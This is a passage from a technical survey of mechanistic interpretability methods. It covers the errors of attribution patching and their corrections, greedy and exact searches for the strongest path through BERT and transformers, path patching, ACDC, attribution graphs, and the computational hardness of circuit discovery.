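Suppose the component above is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes only through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. These add up to 1.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.1. This equals the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant only to keep such components from disappearing from the ranking.

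On the language model Pythia-12B, both fixes reduced false negatives. On a question about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop recovered three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects had cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

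AtP\* still missed a small minority of the important components. Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other approaches Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching random sets of components. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts. Someone tracing a single output doesn't have the benefit of this averaging. For that case, they also offer a statistical test for large effects that remain undetected.

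### Where the error arises

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the final output as the neuron's input changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger in three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting attribution scores with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

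The conclusion is safe for attention heads because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after the attention softmax. Any nonlinearity that matters must come after that output. For the same reason, their results don't conflict with those of Kramár and colleagues, whose saturation problem concerns queries and keys, just before the softmax.

The argument is weaker for neurons. If $z$ is a neuron's input and $g(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

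$$\frac{\mathrm{d}^2 f}{\mathrm{d}z^2} = \frac{\mathrm{d}f}{\mathrm{d}g}\,g''(z) + \frac{\mathrm{d}^2 f}{\mathrm{d}g^2}\,g'(z)^2$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the slope of everything downstream. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, $\frac{1}{2}g''(z)\delta^2$, leaves out that slope, so it would fail even if the rest of the network were linear.

Measurements by Kramár and colleagues also suggest that the activation function is a source of error. On Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 6.2% when they patched them after it. They note that the true effect of the patch is the same in both places, so most of the difference must come from the activation function. Anyone tracing through neurons can therefore reduce the error without extra computation by patching the neurons' outputs.

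### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's correction includes both kinds of curvature, so it doesn't depend on this argument. It adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_i^{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_{a_i} f\cdot\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}H_i\,\delta_i$$

$H_i$ is the Hessian of the output score with respect to the activation of component $i$. Only the product $H_i\delta_i$ is needed, so $H_i$ itself does not have to be stored. One backward pass computes the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with $\delta_i$, which gives $H_i\delta_i$. Including the forward pass, this takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

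For large changes the method can divide the move into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. The theoretical limit on the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. An older alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the way without using curvature:

$$\Delta_i = \int_0^1 \nabla f(a_i + t\delta_i)\cdot\delta_i\,\mathrm{d}t$$

The integral equals the exact effect, so the only error is from replacing it with a finite number of steps. For the attention weight, the methods give:

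| Move | True change | Gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.21 | −0.991 | −0.995 |
| 0 to −6 | −0.498 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.508 | −0.498 |

In the second row, the curvature at the starting point is exactly zero, so a single second-order step changes nothing.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of task: choosing the right name, recalling a fact, and completing a range of years with a larger number. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

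| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

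The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but on factual recall it removes less than a tenth of Llama's error. For Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the patch is too large for the Taylor series to be accurate. Five steps bring the error slightly below its original level.

Zhang and Wang also report error reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads. These are reductions in the median error over all heads and prompts, most of which already had small errors. On Pythia-410M, for example, the median fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. The five strongest components matter more for a trace and are harder to estimate. Another method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the softmax. On Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6% in one comparison, but raised the error on the five strongest components from 68.65% to 75.07% on factual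 recall.

Some of the remaining error may not come from approximating the integral, but from another source such as a mismatch between the patches used for the estimates and those used for the reference. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but for names on Pythia-410M the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. On factual recall in three smaller models, integrated gradients and the five-step correction both had errors of 32% to 64%, yet they were within half a percentage point of each other. Two different ways of approximating the same integral would be unlikely to agree so closely if both were still far from its value. If some of the error does have another source, the factual-recall results are weaker evidence of how nonlinear the models are than they seem.

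### Flagging unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score compares its size with that of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{|\delta_i^{\top}H_i\,\delta_i|}{2\,|\hat\Delta_i|}$$

A high score means that curvature could change the estimate substantially. For the attention weight that moves from 6 to −6, the score is about 6, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. However, a low score does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For the move from 0 to −6, the score is zero, but the gradient overestimates the change by a factor of three.

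The researchers tested how well the score identified estimates with relative errors above 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At the threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of these bad estimates (its recall), but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large (its precision). These rates imply that about 580 of the 3,600 estimates were bad. The score flagged about 1,440 components, of which some 920 were false alarms, and missed about 60 bad estimates. Accepting many false alarms in order to miss few bad estimates is reasonable when the next step is an exact test, since a false alarm only adds some computation.

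Attribution patching can underestimate an important component, as it did for head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2. This head detects repeated tokens, which helps the model notice which name has already appeared twice. Over 50 prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit made of the 20 highest-scoring heads would have left it out. The reliability score was 1.32, high enough to flag the estimate as unreliable. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

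With the correction, the 20 highest-scoring heads matched the true top 20 exactly. Before it, 19 matched and L4H11 was missing. An overall measure of agreement would barely change with the addition of one head, but anyone following paths through the 20 heads would have lost every path through L4H11. Even the corrected estimate for L4H11 was only slightly more than half the true effect, which is enough to include the head in a circuit but not to judge its share of the total.

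### The cost of correcting each component

These corrections are useful only if they take less compute than the exact test, and for individual components they often don't. Patching one head exactly takes one forward pass, while approximating the same number with ten-step integrated gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that this approach would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on an 8-billion-parameter model and present their own method as the feasible alternative, but exact patching would also take much less GPU time.

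Their method would have a clear advantage if one calculation could correct all the components at once. An appendix describes such a shortcut, in which a single Hessian-vector product covers every component and each component takes its own part of the result. The difficulty is that each part then includes interactions with all the other components:

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_i\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

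For the product $ab$, the gradient already gives the correct effect of −1 for each head alone. The shared calculation would add 0.5 to each value, making both wrong. The new values of −0.5 add up to the joint effect of −1, so they divide that effect between the heads rather than measure each head alone. Integrated gradients has a similar shortcut, which moves all the components together and needs only as many passes as there are steps, but its scores also include interactions between components.

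Interactions between attention heads can be large. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) divided the combined curvature linking a head to the others by the head's own curvature. On the name task in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77.2 with all 1,152.

They also timed the alternatives on a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects:

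| Method, name task | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Five-step second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight steps, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact tests of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all of them exactly. On the other two tasks, the exact tests took less than half as long as the correction. These timings depend on the hardware and on how well each method runs in batches, so the gap could narrow. For now, an exact test is usually the better use of computation once a component looks suspicious.

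### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose a method called Guided-AP, which uses exact tests to correct the components that nobody tested. On a single prompt the errors of many neurons have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal a shift that improves the rest. The method works in four steps:

1. It computes attribution-patching estimates for every neuron in a layer.
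2. It measures 64 neurons exactly, choosing them evenly across small, medium and large estimates.
3. It adds the median error of this sample to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't measured.
4. It spends another 192 exact measurements on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

The median matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and +4, the median is −0.2 but the mean is +0.64, so correcting by the mean would shift most estimates in the wrong direction. Sampling the neurons evenly also matters. When the median came from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

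On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact tests of the largest estimates. On the name task, its error was 0.952% in 2.69 seconds. It did not help much in finding the strongest neurons, because both approaches found nearly all of the top ten. It mainly improved estimates of the many small effects, which matter for totals but seldom for identifying a dominant path.

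A second version corrects for errors that recur across prompts. For each model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated the average error of the estimates for each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, without further exact measurements.

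On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the method measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical. The correction also has not been shown to help find the ten strongest heads. It makes average effects more accurate, but it does little to help find a head with a misleadingly small estimate, because it is unlikely to measure such a head.

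Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It replaces the gradients in attribution patching's backward pass with propagation coefficients, which determine how much credit passes back through each operation. The result is no longer a derivative, so the Taylor series doesn't limit its error, and we can check its accuracy only by comparing it with activation patching. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

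### Agreement depends on the model

An estimate that closely matches the exact test in one model may not do so in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimate with the exact test in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the attention block's output in selected layers of the part that generates the robot's movements.

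In GR00T N1.7, the attribution patching estimates closely matched the exact effects measured by activation patching, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors were in the sign of the effect. In four of π0.5's layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Excluding these cases raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

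Kramár and colleagues mention a suggestion that attribution patching may do worse on large components, because replacing a whole layer's output is a bigger change than replacing one neuron's. Component size could have contributed to the errors in π0.5, but Wulff and Cangelosi patched the same kind of component in GR00T N1.7, where the estimates worked well. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Both also differ considerably from ordinary language models, so the figures may not transfer, but they are still a good reason to compare estimated and exact effects on a sample of components before tracing paths through an unfamiliar model. The sample should include components with small estimates, because these had some of the largest errors in π0.5.

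## Searching for the strongest path

Scores for single components, even exact ones, don't show how the components connect. Two attention heads can both have large effects while lying on different paths. Tracing an effect therefore also requires finding the path that carries the largest share of it. Researchers can rank every path in a small network, but in a transformer they have to search, and a fast search can discard the strongest path at an early step.

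### Ranking every path in a small network

The LSTM that chose between "run" and "runs" was small enough for Lu and colleagues to rank every path through its gates, the units that control what the network stores and forgets, by strength. The path with the largest average share enters the second layer's memory at the subject, stays there while the network reads the words in between, and leaves at the verb.

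In their later BERT paper, Lu and colleagues described this as a single path responsible for most of the effect, but the path carried less than half of the positive effect even when the verb directly followed the subject. It also wasn't always the strongest path. For plural subjects with a prepositional phrase, a randomly drawn path was at least as strong 8% to 9% of the time.

The researchers also tested the path by freezing gates at their average activity. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, the full model chose the right verb 87% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% when only the gates on the subject's main path stayed active, and to 51%, about the same as guessing, when only those gates were frozen. So a path with a tenth or less of the positive effect looks nearly indispensable. This is partly because a frozen gate blocks every path through it, so the experiment measured the importance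 of gates that many paths share.

Even this study did not rank every path at the neuron level. Lu and colleagues took the main path through the gates and split one segment of it into 650 paths, one per neuron. Two neurons consistently carried the most influence. This search would have missed a strong neuron on any other path through the gates.

### Patterns and greedy refinement in BERT

BERT has too many paths for this approach, so Lu and colleagues searched over patterns. The influence of a pattern $\pi$ is the summed strength of all the paths it stands for, written $\gamma(\pi)$, averaged over inputs $z$ between a neutral baseline and the real input:

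$$\mathcal{I}(\pi) = \sum_{p\in\gamma(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_z \prod_i \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial p_{i-1}} = \mathbb{E}_z \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial \pi_{i-1}}$$

The second form makes the search practical. It multiplies the total derivatives between neighbouring nodes in the pattern, which backpropagation can compute without listing any paths. Suppose two paths with strengths 2 and 3 lead into a node, and two with strengths 1 and 4 lead out of it. The four complete paths have strengths 2, 8, 3 and 12, which add up to 25. Multiplying the two totals gives the same answer, $(2+3)\times(1+4)=25$.

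The search, called Guided Pattern Refinement, adds one node at a time:

1. It starts with the pattern that contains only the input word and the output, which stands for every path between them.
2. It tries each node in the first layer as an addition and keeps the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
3. It repeats this in each later layer until the pattern has one node per layer.
4. For the finer graph, it then goes back over each step between layers and chooses either one attention head or the skip connection.

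With ten tokens and six layers to fill, steps 1 to 3 take 60 evaluations instead of a million. Step 4 chooses heads only within the pattern of token positions selected by the earlier steps, so it cannot find the strongest path in the finer graph if that path passes through other positions.

The sign of each word's total influence also determines what the search looks for. If a word favours the correct answer overall, the search looks only for the most positive pattern, so it does not report a strong negative path from the same word. Such paths matter when effects cancel.

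In sentences such as "the farmers that the guard likes are young", the subject's grammatical number travelled up through skip connections at the subject's own position. Head 5 in the last layer then moved it to the verb's position. Across all the tasks, skip connections made up about three quarters of the nodes that the search chose between layers.

The way the graph divides a layer partly favours paths through skip connections. If the skip connection has a strength of 1 and each of eight heads has a strength of 0.2, the heads have a combined strength of 1.6, but the skip connection is still stronger than any single head. Skip connections do seem to matter in BERT, though. When the researchers kept only the nodes on the chosen paths, accuracy was 56% to 89%. When they replaced the skip connections on those paths with all the heads at the same points, it fell to between 48% and 58%.

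### How greedy search misses the strongest path

Take a graph in which a source $s$ leads to $a_1$ or $a_2$, then to $b_1$ or $b_2$, and then to the output $t$. The four paths have these strengths:

| | Through $b_1$ | Through $b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $a_1$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Through $a_2$ | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Greedy search first compares the totals for $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are 6 and 1. It picks $a_1$, then chooses between two paths of strength 3. Picking $a_1$ rules out the strongest path, which goes through $a_2$ and has strength 5.

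The search can make this mistake without cancellation, though cancellation makes it easier. If the −4 becomes 0, the totals are 6 and 5, and the search still picks $a_1$. The search can go wrong when one branch contains several moderately strong paths and the strongest path is in a branch with little else. In a graph with a million paths and ten nodes in the first layer, each branch contains 100,000 paths, so this can easily happen.

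A wider search that keeps the two best partial patterns at each layer, instead of one, would find the path of 5 here with about twice the computation. It could still fail if three branches had larger totals than the branch containing the strongest path.

When no path has a negative strength, no path can be stronger than the total of its branch, which also limits how much the search can have missed. In the example with 5 and 0, no path can exceed 6. This limit doesn't hold when signs are mixed, because a branch with a total of 1 could contain paths of +500 and −499.

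### When dynamic programming works

Greedy search would be unnecessary if an exact method were fast enough. Dynamic programming is the standard exact method for finding the best path through a graph. It works forward from the source and stores only the strongest path to each node. In the toy graph, the strongest path to $b_1$ goes through $a_2$ and has strength 5, while the strongest path to $b_2$ goes through $a_1$ and has strength 3. The method then compares the two and returns the right answer. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges. When some derivatives are negative, it must also store the most negative product at each node, because a later negative derivative could turn that product into the largest positive one.

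Du and colleagues generalise backpropagation to find the highest-weighted path by taking the maximum at each node instead of the sum. This works only if the best path to a node remains the best whatever follows it.

Averaging over inputs breaks this condition, as Lu and colleagues point out. Suppose the average covers two inputs, and two partial paths, A and B, lead to the same node:

| | First input | Second input | Average |
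|---|---|---|---|
| Partial path A | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Partial path B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Next edge | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A followed by the edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B followed by the edge | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Dynamic programming would keep A, which has the higher average at the node, and discard B. But A is strong only on the input where the next edge has a derivative of zero, so the complete path through A has no influence. A higher average at the node doesn't guarantee a stronger complete path, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages.

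Lu and colleagues add that dynamic programming would work for plain gradients, which use a single input. This is true when each node is a single number, but the nodes in their BERT graphs are vectors with hundreds of entries. The derivative along an edge is then a matrix, and each partial path gives a vector at the node. Suppose partial path A gives $(5, 0)$, partial path B gives $(2, 2)$, and the gradient of the output at that node is $(0, 3)$. Then A contributes $0\times5+3\times0=0$ and B contributes $0\times2+3\times2=6$. A's vector is longer, but it contributes nothing because the gradient is zero in that direction.

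Vectors therefore cause the same problem as averaging, even with a single input. Treating every entry of every vector as its own node makes dynamic programming valid again for plain gradients, but the search then finds the strongest path through individual entries rather than through whole vectors. An attention head that spreads its influence evenly over hundreds of entries could have the most influence overall and still not appear on that path.

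Exact search also doesn't help if it optimises the wrong quantity. As a baseline, Lu and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the path with the largest product of head-averaged attention weights. When they kept only the nodes on these paths, BERT's accuracy was between 47% and 65%, compared with 96% to 100% for the greedy patterns in the same graph. Attention weights were a poor guide to individual heads too, since on the grammar tasks the greedy search chose the head with the largest weight only 46% to 59% of the time.

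### How good are the patterns found in BERT?

To check the greedy search, Lu and colleagues took 100 words from each of two tasks, verb agreement and sentiment, and compared the pattern it found for each word with 1,000 random alternatives. In the coarse graph on verb agreement, the greedy pattern was stronger than 999.96 alternatives on average. In the other three comparisons, it was stronger than every alternative.

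Some of this success follows from arithmetic. Every path passes through exactly one node in each layer of the coarse graph, so the influences of the candidates at each step add up to the influence of the current pattern. The best candidate is at least as strong as their average, so the greedy pattern can never be weaker than the average random pattern. Beating nearly all the random patterns is a stronger result, but it is weak evidence that the greedy pattern is close to the strongest one.

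An average of 999.96 means about four of the 100,000 alternatives were at least as strong, so the search almost certainly missed the best pattern for at least one word. If the same proportion held throughout the coarse graph, about 40 patterns in every million would be at least as strong as the one the search found.

Beating every random draw wouldn't prove that the search had found the strongest path either. If 100 patterns in a million were stronger, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.905$. In the finer graph, finding no stronger path in 100,000 draws is compatible with about 3 stronger paths in every 100,000, or three million among $10^{11}$ paths.

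Lu and colleagues also report extremely small p-values, but these assume that the strengths of random patterns follow a normal distribution. Multiplying many derivatives tends to produce a few very large values among many small ones. A normal distribution understates how often the very large values occur, and the search looks for those values.

The share of influence that each pattern holds is more informative. In the coarse graph, one pattern per word accounted for 22% to 33% of the positive influence on the grammar tasks and 7% on sentiment. The shares in the finer graph were smaller. If no path had a negative strength, a share above one half would prove that a path was the strongest. All of these shares are well below one half, and because some paths have negative strengths, even a share above one half would not be proof.

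A further test kept the nodes on the patterns of positively influential words and set all the others to zero. These are some of the results:

| Task | Full model | Coarse patterns only | Fine paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 96% | 96% | 70% |
| Verb agreement inside a reported statement | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| "Himself" or "themselves" | 83% | 98% | 78% |
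| "Himself" or "herself" | 73% | 99% | 89% |
| Sentiment | 92% | 97% | 86% |

On three of these tasks the reduced model did better than the full one, though a faithful copy should reproduce the full model's mistakes too. Accuracy rose because the researchers kept only words that pushed towards the correct answer, which removed the evidence for the wrong one. The procedure needs to know the correct answer to decide what to remove. A high score therefore shows that the retained nodes can produce the right answer, but not that the full model relied mainly on them.

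The fine paths are closer to what a trace needs, but their results were weaker. For verb agreement inside a reported statement, accuracy was barely above chance. Either the greedy search missed important heads or the model spreads the computation over more heads than one path can include, and the experiment doesn't show which.

In the coarse graph, a simpler method also came close. It chose the best node in each layer without regard to the nodes already chosen, and gave between 71% and 95%. So most of the retained accuracy comes from finding individually important nodes, and linking them into a chain adds less.

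### Testing chosen paths by intervention

All of these strengths are products of derivatives, so, like gradient scores, they are less reliable when changes are large. Path patching avoids derivatives by changing the input along some paths but not others and rerunning the model. The method first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used it to measure one attention head's effect on another in GPT-2 small, excluding effects that pass through heads in between. The MLPs still responded to the change, so the measured effect included routes through them. In the terms used for BERT, this effect was the influence of a pattern.

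The general version comes from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. It gives every path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and skip connections around both has four paths:

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the ordinary network. To test the path through both layers, a researcher changes only $x_3$ to a different input and leaves the other three alone. The same procedure works for any set of paths. The real input goes along the paths that a hypothesis calls important, and another input goes along the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. The score compares the average change with the change from replacing the input everywhere:

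$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the other paths are replaced}}{\text{average change when all paths are replaced}}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a new "N" with "athan". The standard explanation involves two heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and a later one uses the mark to find what followed last time. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, they measured how much of the later heads' effect on the loss this explanation accounted for, then added paths in three stages:

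| Paths in the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Adding the other first-layer heads at the same positions | 48.6% |
| Adding the last few tokens | 55.2% |
| Adding paths for a tendency to repeat any earlier token | 73.5% |

The standard explanation included the paths that researchers had most reason to expect, but it accounted for just over a quarter of the effect. A plausible explanation can therefore miss much of the influence, though this doesn't prove that a stronger single path existed. The test showed that something was missing but not what it was, so the researchers found each addition to the explanation by inspecting attention patterns and the tokens where the hypothesis failed.

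The score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, so it can miss strong alternatives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority determines the result. With five voters, any of the ten possible groups of three explains the outcome completely, so once three voters are found, the score gives no reason to look for the other two.

Cancellation can hide paths here as well. In the toy graph, we could hypothesize that both paths through $a_2$ are unimportant. Replacing them together would change the output by only 1 out of 7, even though one of them is the strongest path in the graph.

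Path patching also needs someone to propose the paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a simple automatic method that adds heads one at a time in order of their individual effects. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the effect. But they call the greedy method "not at all optimal" and leave an automatic search over combinations of paths to future work.

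### Pruning from the output backwards

ACDC, the automated search that edge attribution patching was meant to speed up, works in the opposite direction. It begins with the whole graph and removes edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input and tries removing each edge that leads into the current node, by replacing what the edge carries with its value from another prompt. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge is gone for good:

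$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

$G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it, $e$ is the edge, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions.

On the toy graph, ACDC would succeed where greedy refinement failed. Suppose it measures the change in the output directly, with a threshold of 2. The edge from $b_2$ to the output carries $3-4=-1$, so ACDC removes it. It then removes the edge from $a_1$ to $b_1$, which leaves only the path with strength 5.

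But a mirror image of the graph defeats it:

| | Through $b_1$ | Through $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Through $a_1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Through $a_2$ | 3 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 1 |

The edge from $b_2$ to the output now carries a total of 1. ACDC removes this edge at the first node, which removes both the strongest path and the −4 that offset it. Greedy refinement from the input would have found this path, because $a_1$ has a total of 8 and $a_2$ a total of −1. Searching in both directions could therefore reveal some of the mistakes that come from searching in only one, though both searches could fail on a graph with cancellation at both ends.

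Redundancy causes a different problem. When either of two signals is enough on its own, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order of the edges affected the result.

One test of ACDC used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that the edges it kept belong to the circuit, but weaker evidence that it missed nothing, because the search by hand was not exhaustive either.

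Two small transformers were a better reference because the researchers had compiled them from known programs and so knew the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly on both when it used replacement values from another prompt, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zero. The result can therefore depend on what replaces a removed edge, and an ordinary language model has no known circuit to check that choice against.

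ACDC also returns a subgraph rather than a ranking of paths. A circuit of 68 edges can contain many paths, and finding the strongest one would still require measuring them.

### Summing every path in a linear model

The searches described so far discard paths because there are too many to follow. Attribution graphs instead simplify the model until the sum over paths is easy to compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs with sparse features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, it then holds two other sources of nonlinearity fixed: where each head attends and how much each layer rescales its input. A correction term adds back whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the simplified model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

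With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features' activity. The strength of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two, through any combination of attention heads and skip connections. Backpropagation computes this sum exactly. There is no greedy choice at this stage, so no route can be lost to one.

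Longer paths, which pass through other features, are also easy to add up in a linear graph. If $W$ is a matrix of edge weights, $W^2$ contains the totals for all two-step paths, $W^3$ those for three-step paths, and so on. The graph has no loops, so the series ends:

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I-W)^{-1} - I$$

The full graph is still too large to read, as even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. This pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by 20%.

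Whether pruning can lose the strongest path depends on how it treats signs. If a node's score is the sum of the absolute strengths of all the paths through it, the score is at least as large as the absolute strength of any one of them. Every node on a strong path then has a high score, and pruning removes weaker nodes first. In the toy graph, $a_2$ would score 9 and $a_1$ would score 6. With signed sums, $a_2$ would score 1 and be pruned first. Summing absolute strengths before pruning is therefore safer for tracing than any of the greedy searches.

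This guarantee applies only to paths between features. Each edge sums the contributions of all the attention heads that link two features. If one head contributes +5 and another −4, the edge has a weight of 1, and taking its absolute value afterwards can't recover the separate contributions. Finding which head carries an effect requires splitting the edge by head.

The simplified model also differs from the original, so even an exact sum over its paths can be wrong about the original. Because the method fixes where each head attends, it leaves out effects that work by changing what a head attends to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affected attention patterns. Paths also stop at the correction terms, which have no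 incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show the origin of an influence that passes through a poorly reproduced part of an MLP.

Without the correction terms and the fixed attention, the best set of features for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To check individual graphs, the researchers changed a feature's activity and compared the effects in the original model with those the graph predicted. The effects generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some deviations. These checks can confirm paths in a graph, but they are less suited to finding paths it left out.

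### How hard is the search in general?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied a problem relevant to whether a better algorithm could avoid these compromises. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* examines the closely related problem of finding small sets of neurons in multilayer perceptrons. One version is to find a set of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input without the other neurons. Another is to find a small set whose activations, patched in from a different input, change the output to match the output for that input.

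Both problems are NP-complete for a given input or set of inputs, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problems remain hard even when the search is restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. The researchers proved that several standard kinds of approximation, which would find a nearly smallest set, are also intractable. Finding a small set that works for every possible input is even harder.

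An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A simple way to find one is to delete neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the resulting circuit can contain a thousand neurons of which only one is known to matter.

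Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest sufficient circuit in general. That would explain why its results are often sensible but include unnecessary parts and vary a good deal between tasks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues research on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

These hardness results don't transfer directly to the strongest path. They concern sets of neurons, and finding the strongest path is easy when every node is a single number and the gradient comes from a single input. They are also worst-case results, so they show that no fast algorithm works for every network but leave open whether one works for trained transformers. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so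 far is against this.

Experiments are needed to measure how often greedy search misses the strongest path in a real transformer. The direct test would rank every path in a small model and check where the greedy choice falls. Lu and colleagues did not report such a test for BERT, and the studies of path patching, ACDC and attribution graphs described above don't include one. The test looks feasible for short sentences in the coarse graph. Comparing 100 words with 1,000 random patterns each took 100,000 evaluations per task, so ranking all the patterns for one word in a graph with a million paths would take about ten times as many. A full ranking remains infeasible in the finer graph, which has $10^{11}$ paths.

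## Tracing training data to a component inside the model

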